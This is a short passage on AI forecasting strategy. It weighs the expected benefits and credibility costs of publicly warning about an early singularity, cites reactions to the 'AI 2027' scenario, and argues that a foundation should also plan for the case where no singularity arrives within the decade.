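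False alarms can also do harm. Suppose a singularity has a 10 percent chance of coming early, and a loud public warning would bring 10 units of benefit if it did. The expected benefit is 1 unit. If no singularity comes early, the people who gave the warning lose credibility, which makes it harder to prepare for a late one. If that harm amounts to 2 units, the expected harm is 1.8 units, so the warning does more harm than good. At these odds, a warning is worthwhile only if a false alarm would do less than about a ninth as much harm as a correct warning would do good.

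Ord expects some damage of this kind when 2027 ends, because many people took *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, as a firm prediction. Giving a range of dates reduces the danger, and so does preparing without predicting a particular year. Some work, such as developing better ways to test AI systems, may help no matter when a singularity comes, which makes the choice between dates less important.

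A foundation should also plan for the possibility that no singularity begins in the next decade. If none has begun by the end of 2036, the chance of one by 2100 is still about 18 percent in the mixture with a 20 percent weight on the inside view. A foundation that had spent everything preparing for an early singularity would then have to start again, with no trained people and perhaps less public trust.
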